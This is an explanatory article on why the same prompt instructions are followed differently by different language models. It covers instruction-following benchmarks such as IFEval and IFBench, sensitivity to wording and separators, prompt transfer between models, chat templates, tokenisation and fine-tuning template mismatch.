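# Why the same prompt instructions work on one language model and fail on another: architecture, fine-tuning data and prompt parsing

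## What controlling a model by prompt means, and how adherence is measured

A large language model is a program that continues text, and people control it mostly through the text they give it, called the *prompt*. A prompt contains a task, such as summarising a contract, and often *directives*, which are instructions about how to carry out the task, such as keeping it formal, staying under 200 words, or replying in JSON (a plain-text format of labelled fields that other software can read). Anyone can write a directive without access to the model's internals, but one model may follow it fully, another may follow only part of it, and a third may ignore it.

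The following prompt contains two directives and a task:

```
+++Reasoning
+++OutputFormat(format=json)
Why did the Roman Empire fall?
```

The first line requires an explanation before the answer, and the second requires valid JSON. Both directives are *declarative*, meaning they state the desired result but not how to produce it. *Adherence* is the share of directives that a model's output satisfies, so an output that explains first but contains no valid JSON scores one out of two.

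### What a model does with the prompt

Software first splits the prompt into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and arranges them in a fixed layout, the chat template, that marks who wrote each part. The model, a neural network, then computes the probability of each token in its vocabulary coming next. The software picks one, adds it to the end of the text and runs the network again, so a 300-token answer takes 300 runs.

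The characters "+++OutputFormat(format=json)" enter that loop as tokens, just as the words "Roman Empire" do, and no part of the loop interprets them as a command. They can affect the answer only by shifting the probabilities, for instance by making an opening brace more likely than "The" as the first token. Whether they shift the probabilities far enough depends a good deal on what the network learned in training.

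The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by more than 100 experts, describes two main stages of training. In *pretraining*, the developer trains the network on billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months to produce a *base model*. A base model is good at continuing text but has no particular tendency to follow instructions. Given the prompt above, it may well produce two more questions about Rome, since lists of questions are common on the web. *Post-training* teaches the model to follow instructions. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer trains the model further on chosen examples, such as prompts paired with the desired responses. In reinforcement learning, the developer rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones, and the reward can come from a programmed check on whether the output met a constraint. Two models with identical pretraining can therefore respond quite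 differently to the same instruction.

The model also seldom receives only what the user typed. ChatGPT, for example, is a system that combines several models, including GPT-5, with a chat interface, web access and other software. The company that runs such a system usually puts standing instructions, the *system prompt*, ahead of the user's messages, so the model's input may include a page of text that the user has never seen. Artificial Analysis's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* includes a system prompt used to test models on office work. It describes a simulated workplace, sets a limit of 500 steps and requires the model to finish by calling a particular tool. The task arrives in a separate prompt.

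Many current models also write a *reasoning trace*, which is working that comes before the final answer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of a riddle about something that sits dry until it drowns. A model without a trace answers "sugar cube", while a reasoning model considers a pencil, coffee beans and a candle before correctly answering "coffee bean". A model can reason for pages in a trace that the product hides and then give only the answer. Whether that counts as following the first line of the Rome prompt, "+++Reasoning", depends on how one defines the directive.

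### Prompt Decorators

The definition comes from *Prompt Decorators* (Heris, 2025), which proposes a compact notation to replace wordy directives, on the grounds that small changes in phrasing can change a model's behaviour a great deal. A decorator consists of three plus signs, a name and, optionally, parameters in brackets. The term comes from Python, where a decorator wraps a function and adds behaviour without changing the function's own code.

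Heris defines twenty decorators. Twelve, including +++StepByStep, +++Debate and +++Critique, govern how the model works through a task. Two, +++OutputFormat and +++Tone, govern the form of the output. The other six manage the conversation. For example, +++ChatScope keeps decorators in force for later messages, and +++Clear cancels them. +++Reasoning requires a labelled "Reasoning" block in the response, followed by a marked "Final Answer", so a hidden trace would not satisfy it. +++OutputFormat requires the final output to follow the named structure strictly.

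Users can stack decorators, which take effect from top to bottom, and Heris describes six stages of processing. For the Rome prompt they would run roughly like this:

1. Parsing extracts the two names, the parameter "json" and the order of the lines.
2. Scope resolution merges them with any decorators still in force from earlier in the chat.
3. Planning and interaction has nothing to do here. With +++Planning or +++Interactive in the prompt, it would produce a plan or a clarifying question.
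4. Reasoning and generation produces the explanation and the answer.
5. Formatting and expression turns them into JSON.
6. Introspection and export lists the active decorators or exports the conversation, if the user wants that.

Ordinary chat use has no compiler to carry out these six stages and make the outcome predictable, although the description reads as if it did. Heris describes a prototype in which a software layer handles each decorator as a function, and others have built interpreters, including one from synaptiai that rewrites +++OutputFormat into plain English before the model reads it. But the usage instructions in *Prompt Decorators Framework*, which Heris posted online as smkalami, begin with pasting a file of definitions into the chat or the system prompt, after which the model will supposedly "remember" them. The six stages are then just more text in the prompt, which the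 model imitates as well as it can by predicting one token after another. Without the file, the model has only the decorator's name to go on, so the same three lines test different things depending on whether someone pasted the definitions first.

Heris acknowledges that decorators rely on pattern recognition, not deterministic parsing, so their effect can drift between sessions. For example, +++StepByStep may give coarse steps one day and fine ones the next. Stacked decorators can interfere with each other, as when formatting cuts the reasoning short. Open-weight models, which anyone can download, may treat decorators as plain text, and fine-tuned models may overfit to the pattern. These warnings are hard to reconcile with the paper's promise of a "deterministic processing pipeline", and for the pasted-file version they are more believable than that promise.

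The paper concludes that the performance of decorators depends heavily on the model's architecture, its fine-tuning data, and the fidelity of prompt parsing. Architecture is the way the network is built. *Parsing fidelity* is best taken broadly, as how closely the prompt that reaches the model and the output that reaches the user keep their intended structure.

Architecture, fine-tuning data and prompt parsing are plausible causes of differences in adherence, but the claim is an untested hypothesis. Heris explicitly chose not to use a benchmark, and instead ran representative prompts and judged the outputs qualitatively for fidelity to the intent, stability when decorators are combined, and transparency. The paper contains no experiment that changes the architecture or the training data and records the effect on adherence. It is also unclear how much each of the three factors matters, and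 one of them could account for nearly all of the difference. Testing the hypothesis requires a quantitative measure of adherence.

### Counting what a model followed

The usual measure of adherence is IFEval, a benchmark that a team at Google published in November 2023 (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023, *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models*). It uses only *verifiable constraints*, meaning directives that a short program can check. The 25 types include word counts, required and forbidden keywords, a fixed number of bullet points, no commas, and JSON for the entire output. The team attached one to three constraints to each base prompt, removed illogical combinations (such as five paragraphs in under 20 words), varied the phrasing and edited the results by hand, which left 541 prompts.

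Two choices go into an IFEval score. One is how forgiving the check should be. *Strict* scoring runs the check on the response exactly as it stands. This produces some silly failures: a response ends with the required sentence, but in bold type, and the string no longer matches. *Loose* scoring therefore runs the check on eight versions of the response, namely the original and every combination of three edits: strip the asterisks that mark bold or italics, delete the first line, delete the last line. For a response *r* and an instruction *i*,

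loose(*r*, *i*) = 1 if strict(*t*(*r*), *i*) = 1 for at least one version *t*(*r*), and 0 otherwise.

The loose score can never fall below the strict one, because the unedited response is among the eight versions checked. But it can count a failure as a pass, as Zhou and colleagues acknowledge. For example, a response that exceeds its word limit may pass once its first line is removed.

If the model answers the Rome prompt with "Sure, here is the answer:" followed by flawless JSON, the response fails the strict check and passes the loose one. *Effectively Controlling Reasoning Models through Thinking Intervention* (2025) uses this case to explain the difference between the two checks. If the model instead follows +++Reasoning by writing a five-line "Reasoning" block above the JSON, the response fails both checks, because loose scoring removes only one line from the top. To satisfy both directives,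 the model has to put the explanation in its own field inside the JSON, although the prompt doesn't mention this.

The other choice is whether to score each instruction or each prompt. *Per-instruction* accuracy is the share of all instructions that the responses satisfy. *Per-prompt* accuracy is the share of prompts whose response satisfies every instruction. Suppose a model gets four prompts with two instructions each and satisfies six of the eight instructions. Its per-instruction score is 75%. If both misses are in the same prompt, its per-prompt score is also 75%, because the other three prompts are fully satisfied. If the misses are in two different prompts, the per-prompt score falls to 50%. The per-prompt figure is more useful to someone whose software crashes on any violation, while someone who wants to know which instructions a model handles badly needs the per-instruction figure.

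Two choices with two options each give four scores. In the original results from Zhou and colleagues, for OpenAI's GPT-4 and Google's much weaker PaLM 2 S, they spread out as follows:

| Score | GPT-4 | PaLM 2 S |
|---|---|---|
| Per prompt, strict | 76.89% | 43.07% |
| Per prompt, loose | 79.30% | 46.95% |
| Per instruction, strict | 83.57% | 55.76% |
| Per instruction, loose | 85.37% | 59.11% |

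Later papers differ in how they turn these four figures into a single IFEval score. *Effectively Controlling Reasoning Models through Thinking Intervention* uses the per-prompt strict figure alone, while *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data* (2026) averages all four. On the same responses, GPT-4 scores 76.9% under the first convention and 81.3% under the second. For PaLM 2 S the gap is eight points. A small difference between IFEval scores from different papers may therefore come from the convention rather than the models.

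Another concern is that high IFEval scores may not carry over to new constraints. By 2025, models with as few as two billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network; large models have hundreds of billions) scored above 80% on it. In *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025) argue that most models overfit to its 25 constraint types. Their replacement, IFBench, has 58 new ones, which cover things like counting, copying and sentence structure. For example, a response may need two declarative sentences for every question, no two consecutive words with the same first letter, or a given keyword at a set position in a particular sentence. They added these constraints to 300 unreleased prompts from real users' conversations and kept IFEval's strict and loose scoring. Leading models at the time, such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored below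 50%.

Scores have risen since. In November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *IFBench Benchmark* ranked xAI's Grok 4.3 first with 83.3%, using a version with 294 prompts, each run five times. A high IFBench score takes more than general capability, though. Ai2 (2026), the institute behind IFBench, reported in May that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 ranked near the top of a general ability index, while the leading Claude models scored between 54.3% and 58.6% on IFBench.

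### What a program can check, and what needs a judge

A program is well suited to checking the JSON half of the Rome prompt, since a text either parses as JSON or it doesn't. Other automated checks are less reliable than they seem. One IFBench constraint requires quotations nested at least three levels deep, but the sample results on Stanford AIMS Lab's *IFBench* page include an answer marked correct whose quotations go only two levels deep. The answer contains the word "one's" inside a quotation, so the checker probably counted the apostrophe as a quotation mark.

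A bigger limitation is that a program can't check many of the directives people write. Zhou and colleagues give "write with a funny tone" as an instruction whose standard is unclear, and +++Tone(style=formal) has the same problem. +++Reasoning can be partly checked. A program can confirm that a block labelled "Reasoning" comes before one labelled "Final Answer", but not that the reasoning is good or supports the answer.

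That leaves human readers, who are slow and expensive, or a second language model acting as judge. Judges also need testing, but according to *IF-RewardBench* (2026), many benchmarks for testing them take their labels from judge models or scripts, with no human verification. *MCJudgeBench* (Lee, Koh and colleagues, 2026) used human annotators, who labelled 653 constraints, from word counts to style, as satisfied, partly satisfied or violated. Three of the annotators agreed closely on a shared sample (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement). The judge models matched the human labels in 77% to 86% of cases.

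But 555 of the 653 constraints were satisfied, so a judge that always answered "yes" would be right 85% of the time, more often than eight of the eleven judge set-ups tested. The judges do better on macro-F1, which gives the three labels equal weight. They score between 0.44 and 0.64, while always answering "yes" would score about 0.31. They are still weak at identifying violations and weaker at identifying partial satisfaction, which they tend to label as full. When Lee and colleagues put the same question to the same judge five times, the verdict changed at least once for 3% of the constraints with the most consistent judge and for 35% with the least consistent. If a judge like these scores one model five points above another on formality, the gap may come from the judge rather than the models.

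## How far the same instruction varies between models and wordings

Models with similar general ability can differ widely in how well they follow exact instructions. In May 2026, Claude Opus 4.7 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the same score on Artificial Analysis's general ability index. On IFBench, which tests instruction following, Ai2 reported 77.1% for the Gemini model, at least 18 points above Opus 4.7. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 75.9% and xAI's Grok 4.20 scored 82.9%. The scores cluster by developer. For instance, three Gemini models scored within a point of each other, although one of them, Flash-Lite, is much lighter than Pro.

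By November, Artificial Analysis scored MiniMax-M3 level with Grok 4.20. Grok 4.3 had gained two points since May, though the newer figure was for a "medium" setting. If one model's score can move two points between listings, a two-point gap between two models doesn't mean much, but a twenty-point gap does.

Every model fails often on harder tests. *ComplexIF* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) spreads up to three IFBench constraints over a conversation of four to ten user messages and requires the final response to satisfy all of them. It includes only tasks on which a strong model (GPT-5.4 or Claude Opus 4.6) satisfied every constraint at least once in eight attempts, so all 1,245 tasks are possible. The 14 models tested, all from earlier in 2026 or before, passed 25.1% of the tasks on average. The best, Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed 48.4%.

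Much of the difficulty comes from stacking constraints. The average pass rate was 33.4% with one constraint, 20.5% with two and 12.5% with three. With three constraints, the Claude and open-weight models all kept about a third of their one-constraint pass rate, whether that rate was 16% or 41%.

Some of the gap between models in this test comes from whether reasoning was switched on. Xu and colleagues ran the proprietary models with it on and nearly all the open-weight ones with it off. Switching it on for Qwen3.5 27B raised the pass rate from 22.3% to 37.6%. Increasing Qwen3.5's size from 4 billion to 27 billion parameters had added only about seven percentage points.

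The gaps shrink when the instructions are easy. *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition* (2026) reports compliance rates for agents running on three models, ranging from 93.8% for GLM to 97.1% for Gemma. *ComplexIF* also has a second set of tasks with looser requirements, such as keeping a persona or writing for a certain audience. On these tasks, the models satisfied 90.6% of individual requirements on average, compared with 37.5% of the exact format constraints.

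### Rewording the prompt

A single model can also pass with one version of a request and fail with another. Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following*, tested 46 models on what they call "cousin prompts". They started from the IFEval prompts and had a language model write variants of three kinds:

- A rephrasing keeps the constraint and changes the words around it.
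- A distractor adds a compatible constraint, such as blank lines between paragraphs, which the checker then ignores.
- A reconfiguration changes the constraint or the task, so that "at least 400 words" may become "around 450 words".

Each test case has ten variants, and a model gets credit only if it passes all ten. GPT-5 scored 95.9% on the original IFEval but about 78% on the variants, a relative drop of 18.3%. The relative drop was 54.7% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 61.8% for the small Qwen3-0.6B.

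These drops look alarming, but they overstate the effect of wording. Suppose that wording had no effect at all, and that GPT-5 simply failed 4.1% of prompts at random. The chance of passing ten in a row would be

0.959¹⁰ ≈ 0.66,

which is lower than the 78% that Dong and colleagues measured. GPT-5's failures must therefore bunch together on certain test cases, and a drop of this size is no evidence that rewording causes them. The right baseline would be ten runs of the same unchanged prompt. Some cousins are also just harder than the original, since a response of 700 words satisfies "at least 400" but not "around 450".

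The change in rankings is better evidence. If every model failed at random, raising each score to the tenth power would not change their order. But Gemma 3 27B rose from 17th place on IFEval to 7th on the cousins. Places change easily when scores are close, but a jump of ten suggests that some models are more consistent than their accuracy implies.

Dong and colleagues also ran a pilot that changed one thing at a time. They took 48 IFEval prompts with word limits, varied the number from 50 to 800 in steps of ten, and combined each number with "at least", "at most" and "around". They ran the resulting 10,944 prompts on Qwen3-8B. Changing "at most 600" to "at most 610" could make many cases fail, even though any response that meets the first limit also meets the second. A harder constraint can't explain these failures, so the model must have written longer responses.

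### Changing one character

Studies of prompt layout found large effects before anyone tested cousin prompts. Melanie Sclar and colleagues reported in 2023 that a prompt's formatting could change a model's performance by up to 76 points on some tasks. Su, Zhang and colleagues cite that result in *A single character can make or break your LLM evals* (2025), in which they changed a single character.

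Test prompts often include a few worked examples before the real question, with a separator between them. Su and colleagues tried 30 separators, including commas, hashtags and question marks, while keeping the examples and questions the same. They measured accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering subjects from history to mathematics. Accuracy with the best and worst separators differed by 18.3 points for Llama-3.1-8B, 23.5 for Qwen2.5-7B and 29.4 for Gemma-2-9B. (The paper's abstract gives "±23%", but the spread is the full difference between best and worst.) Su and colleagues could make any of the models they ranked come first by choosing the separator.

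Larger models were no more consistent. On a test of common-sense questions, scores varied by 29.1 points for Llama-3.1-8B and 40 points for the 70-billion-parameter version. GPT-4o had the widest spread on MMLU, from 78.6% with "@" to 33.0% with "?".

The gap between the best and worst separators is a poor guide to the typical one, though. GPT-4o averaged 69.3% across all the separators with a standard deviation of 8.8, which puts the question mark more than four standard deviations below the mean. That one character accounts for over half of the variance. Someone who separates examples with a line break, as Su and colleagues recommend, is unlikely to see a loss near 45 points. Telling the model which separator the prompt uses also helps, and raised Qwen2.5-7B's MMLU accuracy by 14.2 points.

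### Translating a system prompt

Translation changes every word of an instruction while trying to preserve its meaning. Mason (2026), in *Imperative Interference*, took the system prompt of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and used Gemini Flash 2.0 to translate it into Mandarin, French and Spanish. The prompt has 56 blocks, and Mason identified 22 that can be removed without breaking the agent. For these he wrote 22 probes, which are user messages designed to bring out the behaviour that a block asks for. The probes stayed in English throughout. Four models answered each probe three times, with these average scores (1 is full adherence):

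| Model | English | Mandarin | French | Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.853 | 0.783 | 0.774 | 0.736 |
| Gemini Flash 2.0 | 0.781 | 0.765 | 0.693 | 0.755 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.799 | 0.786 | 0.771 | 0.757 |
| Mistral Medium 3.1 | 0.726 | 0.819 | 0.753 | 0.788 |

The Spanish prompt lowered Haiku's adherence by 13.8% and raised Mistral's by 8.5%. But with only 22 probes, one probe changing from full marks to zero, or the reverse, moves the average by 0.045. Haiku's loss is equivalent to fewer than three such changes, and Mistral's gain to fewer than two.

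The individual probes are more informative than the averages. One block tells the model to hand complex analysis to a tool called Explore. The Spanish translation turned the tool's name into the ordinary verb "explorar", and Haiku's score on that probe fell from 1.00 to 0.22, about 30% of its total loss in Spanish. On another probe, Haiku improved from 0.50 to 1.00 in Mandarin, where the translation had added bold type to the word "prefer". So the instruction wasn't quite the same in every language, and Mason had no native speakers check it. But all four models received the same Spanish text, so a poor translation can't by itself explain why one got worse and another got better.

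Mason's explanation is that commands carry different social force in different languages. To test this, he rewrote a block about code commits as statements of fact instead of commands, such as "Disabled: TodoWrite, Task tools". He calls this style "declarative". The variance between languages fell by 81%, with a p-value of 0.045. Mason compared the effect with only 21 untouched probes, so this was the lowest p-value the test could produce (1/22), and the design could provide only limited evidence.

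Nearly all of the effect came from Haiku, which went from 0.00 to 1.00 in Mandarin. Mason gives contradictory scores for Gemini on the same block, first 1.00 in Mandarin and later zero in every language.

He also removed blocks one at a time. In English, every removal lowered Haiku's overall adherence, but in Spanish most removals raised it, as if the instructions were interfering with each other. He tested this on only one model and one system prompt.

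### Moving a prompt to another model

People who tune a prompt for one model and then switch to another face all these differences at once. *Surrogate Fidelity* (Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues, 2026) measured how much performance drops after such a switch, using eleven models from the Llama, Qwen, GPT and Gemini families. The models had to decide whether a passage supports a statement, contradicts it or does neither. A program called GEPA optimized the system prompt for each model separately over 20 rounds. The researchers then tested each model's prompt on the other ten models, for a total of 110 transfers.

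A borrowed prompt lowered accuracy by 1.4% on average compared with the recipient model's ordinary prompt, or five or six of the 400 questions. The recipients gave the same answer with both prompts 90.4% of the time. The grid isn't symmetric, so a prompt may transfer well from one model to another but badly in the other direction.

This small average may understate how much an instruction's effect varies between models. In a related experiment, Chlenski and colleagues gave all eleven models the same ten alternative system prompts and measured how far each prompt shifted each model towards one answer or another. They compared the shifts in pairs of models, question by question. The average r² was 0.092, meaning that the shift in one model accounted for about 9% of the variation in the other's. The interfaces of hosted models omit some of the probabilities needed for this calculation, which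 may distort the figure. But it was no higher among the Qwen models, for which the researchers had complete data.

Prompts tuned for chess puzzles transferred better. *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026) reports 49 transfers between models, of which 31 raised accuracy, 16 lowered it and two made no difference. The prompt tuned for Jev 1.13 raised accuracy on all seven other models, by 0.18 to 3.10 points. A plausible reason is that good chess advice helps any model, while a prompt tuned on one model's mistakes may correct habits that another model doesn't have.

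Prompts can also transfer only partially between models. *One Model, Many Modes* (2026) covers sets of system prompts that make a model's creative writing more varied. Prompts developed on Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B increased the diversity of Qwen3-1.7B's writing by only 64% to 67% as much as prompts developed on Qwen3-1.7B itself.

All of these prompts were fairly complete. In *How Much Prompt Is Enough?*, Alfageeh, Gopinath and Alipour (2026) first cut prompts down to the minimum. The models had to turn requests for Python functions into logical formulas, and the prompt included a 1,749-character worked example. For each of six models, the researchers deleted pieces of the example and kept a deletion only if the model's output stayed the same. On average, this removed 65.3% of the characters. They then gave each shortened example to the other five models, ten times each, and repeated the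 whole exercise at a second temperature (a setting for how randomly the software picks the next token).

| | Temperature 0 | Temperature 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Transfers with usable output | 22 of 30 | 28 of 30 |
| Average accuracy of those transfers | 78.1% | 75.1% |

Only one shortened example, cut to about 63 tokens for Qwen-2.5-32b at temperature 0, failed on every other model. At temperature 0.5, the example for the same model was cut only to about 97 tokens, and it worked on all five others with an average accuracy of 93.4%. An example cut to about 29 tokens for Llama-3.3-70B reached only about 49% on the other models. Text that is unnecessary for one model may be necessary for another, so a prompt meant for several models should probably not be as short as possible.

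Companies that build products on these models have to plan for such failures. *Prompt Migration* (2025) describes how Tursio, a software company, moves to a new model version. The team runs a set of test tasks on the new version, uses a prompting guide to rewrite the prompts for the tasks that fail, and repeats this until everything passes. It then runs a second set of tests to check that the existing workload still runs correctly. If something breaks, the team adds new cases to the first set and starts again. Tursio's first migration took a couple of months, and this procedure cut that to a couple of weeks. This is one company's experience, but it suggests that differences that look small as averages can take weeks of work to fix.

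### How much of the variation comes from scoring

Part of this variation may come from rigid scoring. A scorer that expects a bare letter may reject a correct answer inside a full sentence. If a new separator leads a model to answer in full sentences, its measured accuracy can fall even though its answers are as accurate as before.

The reply is most convincing for the separator results. GPT-4o scored 33% when a question mark separated the examples, not far above the 25% expected from guessing. The question mark is unlikely to have wiped out most of the model's knowledge of history and physics. The model may have given many answers in the wrong form, though we can't tell from accuracy alone.

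That argument is weaker for tests of whether a model follows instructions. On IFEval, switching from strict to loose scoring narrowed the per-prompt accuracy gap between GPT-4 and PaLM 2 S by only about 1.5 percentage points. Alfageeh and colleagues also scored leniently, accepting formulas that Qwen-2.5-72b had written in ordinary prose, but eight of their 30 transfers at temperature 0 still produced nothing usable.

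For directives that need a judge, Xu and colleagues had three models score the same responses. Changing the judge moved a model's score by 7.1 points on average and by as much as 8.7, but the rankings hardly changed, with correlations of at least 0.97 between any two judges. Differences between judges can therefore easily explain why two papers give the same model different scores, but not why one model beats another under the same judge. The stable rankings also reduce the concern about bias toward Claude Opus 4.6, which wrote the tasks in this set, served as one of the judges and finished first.

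Another objection is that when an instruction asks for JSON, a response in the wrong format is a real failure for the user, because the software that receives it will be as strict about format as any benchmark.

### Why these comparisons can't name a cause

If the IFBench gap between Grok and Claude is real, it could come from the models' architecture, training data, size or *serving stack* (the software that formats the prompt, runs the model and interprets its output). Grok and Claude differ in all four, so the gap alone can't show how much each one contributes.

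Testing more models doesn't identify the cause, because the possible causes don't vary independently. Models from one developer tend to share an architecture, a training recipe and serving software. IFBench scores cluster by developer, as we would expect whether the decisive factor were architecture, training data or software.

Alfageeh and colleagues used a regression to investigate why they could shorten the prompt much further for some models than for others. Model size explained 54% of the variance. A variable they call "family" explained 91%, and they conclude that architecture and training choices matter a great deal. But their six models come from four families, and the variable has a separate value for each model. With two runs per model, the 91% mostly reflects the similarity between runs of the same model. They could also remove 16.5 percentage points more text for Gemma-2-9b than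 for the similarly sized Llama-3.1-8B. Size is unlikely to explain that difference, but as they acknowledge, architecture or training data could.

Guesses about training data aren't much more reliable. Mason chose models with different language backgrounds and describes Mistral as trained on French and other diverse data, but Mistral did best in Mandarin.

The serving stack is the hardest of the four to observe from outside. Su and colleagues focused on open models because companies such as OpenAI process prompts in undisclosed ways and may route them to different models. A test of "GPT-4o" therefore measures whatever OpenAI's service did that day. Even an open model can score differently depending on which provider runs it.

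A few of the comparisons hold nearly everything fixed. When Xu and colleagues switched reasoning on for Qwen3.5 27B, the weights and tasks stayed the same, so the 15-point gain came from reasoning. To test Heris's three factors with the same kind of control, researchers would have to train different architectures on the same data, fine-tune one base model on different data, and run one finished model through different software.

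## How a prompt is converted into the tokens a model reads

Chat software stores a conversation as a list of messages, each with some content and a *role*, such as "system" or "user", that records who wrote it. A network can't take in a list like this. As Hugging Face's *Chat templates* explains, even a chat model only continues a sequence of tokens, so software has to convert the list first. It does this in four steps:

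1. The *chat template*, a short program supplied with the model, joins the messages into one string and puts markers around each message to show its role and where it ends.
2. The template adds the markers that open the assistant's turn. Without them, the model may carry on with the user's message, for instance by adding a second question about Rome.
3. The *tokeniser* cuts the string into pieces from a fixed vocabulary.
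4. The tokeniser replaces each piece with its number in that vocabulary. The network receives only the numbers.

The vocabulary usually comes from *byte-pair encoding*, an algorithm that starts with single bytes, finds the most frequent pair of neighbours in a large body of text, merges that pair into a new token, and repeats. Common words end up as one token and rarer words as several. Qwen's *Key Concepts*, the documentation for Alibaba's Qwen models, gives the example of "tokenization", which splits into "token" and "ization". Qwen's vocabulary has 151,643 tokens made this way, and an English token typically covers three or four characters.

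OpenAI's guide to the layout that its open-weight gpt-oss models use, *OpenAI Harmony Response Format* (2025), shows the sentence "2 + 2 = 4." as the token numbers 17, 659, 220, 17, 314, 220, 19, 13. Both 2s are token 17, and token 220 is a single space.

Mistakes at this stage often produce no error message. For example, some tokenisers add a start-of-text marker that the template has already added, and Hugging Face warns that such duplicates can hurt performance.

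### The Rome prompt in two templates

Suppose an operator puts the two decorators from the Rome prompt into the system prompt, and the user types only the question. The table shows what the model receives under ChatML, the layout Qwen uses, and under OpenAI's Harmony.

| Part of the prompt | ChatML (Qwen3) | Harmony (gpt-oss) |
|---|---|---|
| Before the operator's text | Nothing | A system message with the model's identity, dates, reasoning level and list of output channels |
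| The two decorators | A turn-opening marker, the word "system", the two lines, a turn-closing marker | A message-opening marker, the word "developer", a marker that ends the header, the heading "Instructions", the two lines, a message-closing marker |
| The question about Rome | The same layout, with the word "user" | The same markers, with the word "user" and no heading |
| Start of the answer | A turn-opening marker and the word "assistant" | A message-opening marker and the word "assistant", after which the model names a channel |

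The operator's instructions therefore go in the system turn under ChatML and in the developer message under Harmony. The name changed in OpenAI (2024), which describes the "developer" role as the former "system" role. When instructions conflict, OpenAI ranks system messages above developer messages, and developer messages above user messages.

Harmony also has its own places for what the decorators request. A line in the system message sets the reasoning level, and a "Response Formats" section at the end of the developer message can hold a JSON schema describing the fields wanted. OpenAI warns that the schema only influences the model and doesn't guarantee valid output. The model writes its reasoning in a channel called "analysis" and its answer in one called "final". OpenAI advises developers not to show the analysis channel to users, and reasoning hidden there wouldn't satisfy +++Reasoning.

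Templates can also add text that nobody in the conversation wrote. According to Hugging Face's *The 4 Things Qwen-3's Chat Template Teaches Us*, earlier Qwen templates commonly inserted a default system prompt that introduced the model as a helpful assistant from Alibaba Cloud, while Qwen3's inserts none. The same messages can therefore produce different input for two generations of one model family.

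Software can write the start of the model's answer, which is called *prefilling*. If the software places an opening brace after the assistant's markers, the model will probably continue with JSON. With a reasoning model, though, prefilling the answer closes the reasoning block first, as Hugging Face notes, so the model can no longer use the block to work through the problem.

### Models with no system role

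Some templates have no place for a system prompt. Gemma 3 and earlier models allow only the roles "user" and "model", according to Google's *Gemma formatting and system instructions*, which tells developers to put system-level instructions inside the first user message. The operator's instructions and the user's question then appear between the same pair of markers and can be told apart only by their wording. *TemplateError*, a Hugging Face discussion thread, records that developers got an error when they sent an early Gemma model a separate system message. Gemma 4 has a separate system turn, according to Google's *Gemma 4 Prompt Formatting*.

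Even the position of the system prompt can change between versions of Mistral's tokeniser. According to Mistral AI's *Demystifying Mistral's Instruct Tokenization & Chat Templates*, the first version places the system prompt before the first user message by default, and the second places it before the last. In a twenty-message conversation, a directive such as "keep it formal" therefore appears at the start with the first version and just before the newest question with the second.

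This default confused even people who work with the templates. In *Update chat_template on tokenizer_config*, a contributor proposed changing a Mistral template to move the system prompt to the first user message. Mistral's staff replied that the existing placement was right for that version. If they had accepted the change, anyone using the template would have sent the model a different layout from the one Mistral's own software produces.

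### Ordinary tokens and special tokens

A tokeniser splits "+++Reasoning" into pieces as it does any other text, perhaps "+++", "Reasoning" or "+++", "Reason" and "ing", depending on its vocabulary. Such pieces appear many times in pretraining data, but in other settings. For instance, lines that start with "+++" are common in records of changes to computer code. Little in that data would connect the sequence with writing a labelled explanation before an answer, so the decorator's effect has to come from the ordinary meaning of "reasoning" or from definitions elsewhere in the prompt.

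A *special token* is a single vocabulary entry that the developer reserves for one job. In Harmony, token 200006 opens a message and token 200007 closes it. Each also has a written form for people to read, but changing that form while keeping the number would not change the model's behavior.

A model learns what a special token does during training. Gemma 4 has one that marks the beginning and end of every text value in a tool call, and Google explains that braces or quotation marks between two of these tokens count as literal text. Another token turns on the model's reasoning. By contrast, the brackets and equals sign in "+++OutputFormat(format=json)" are ordinary punctuation, and the model has to infer from context that "json" is a setting.

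Mistral's first tokeniser encoded the markers around a user's message as ordinary text, and later versions made each marker a special token with its own number. Mistral AI's *Control Tokens* gives efficiency and security as reasons for the change, since a marker then takes up one token instead of several and users can't easily forge one by typing it.

### Why fine-tuning ties behaviour to the template

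A base model doesn't know the chat template until supervised fine-tuning, when the developer formats every example with it, so the model learns which answers should follow a prompt surrounded by the template's markers. Google says developers who fine-tune a base Gemma model can choose any markers, as long as they use the same ones afterwards. Mistral-7B-Instruct and Zephyr-7B were fine-tuned from the same Mistral base model with different markers, and Hugging Face warns that either would perform drastically worse with the wrong ones.

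Later training can weaken a chat model's ability to follow instructions if the training text lacks the chat template. To teach chat models new facts, *The Future of Facts* (2026) first trained them on plain sentences with no template. This strongly degraded instruction following, so the researchers wrapped every sentence as a user message instead.

The best test of how much a mismatch costs is a few years old. Lyu, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Keeping LLMs Aligned After Fine-tuning*, fine-tuned Meta's Llama-2-7b-chat on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, using five templates. They then tested each resulting model under all five. Four of the templates combine two choices. The wording around the problem is either minimal or the longer standard text of Alpaca, an early instruction-tuned model, and Llama's chat markers are either present or absent. These are the percentages of problems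 solved:

| Trained with | Tested: minimal | Tested: Alpaca | Tested: minimal + markers | Tested: Alpaca + markers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 15.3 | 9.1 | 20.3 | 20.6 |
| Minimal | 33.0 | 27.0 | 31.9 | 27.0 |
| Alpaca | 6.1 | 34.0 | 21.3 | 32.2 |
| Minimal + markers | 25.1 | 20.8 | 33.4 | 24.7 |
| Alpaca + markers | 7.5 | 32.5 | 15.6 | 33.1 |

Every model scored 33% or 34% when tested with the template used in its fine-tuning, whichever template that was. Across all five templates, the average score was 33.4% with a match, 24.2% with a mismatch and 14.4% before fine-tuning, so a mismatch erased about half of the gain from fine-tuning. In three of the twenty mismatched combinations, the model scored lower than it had before fine-tuning.

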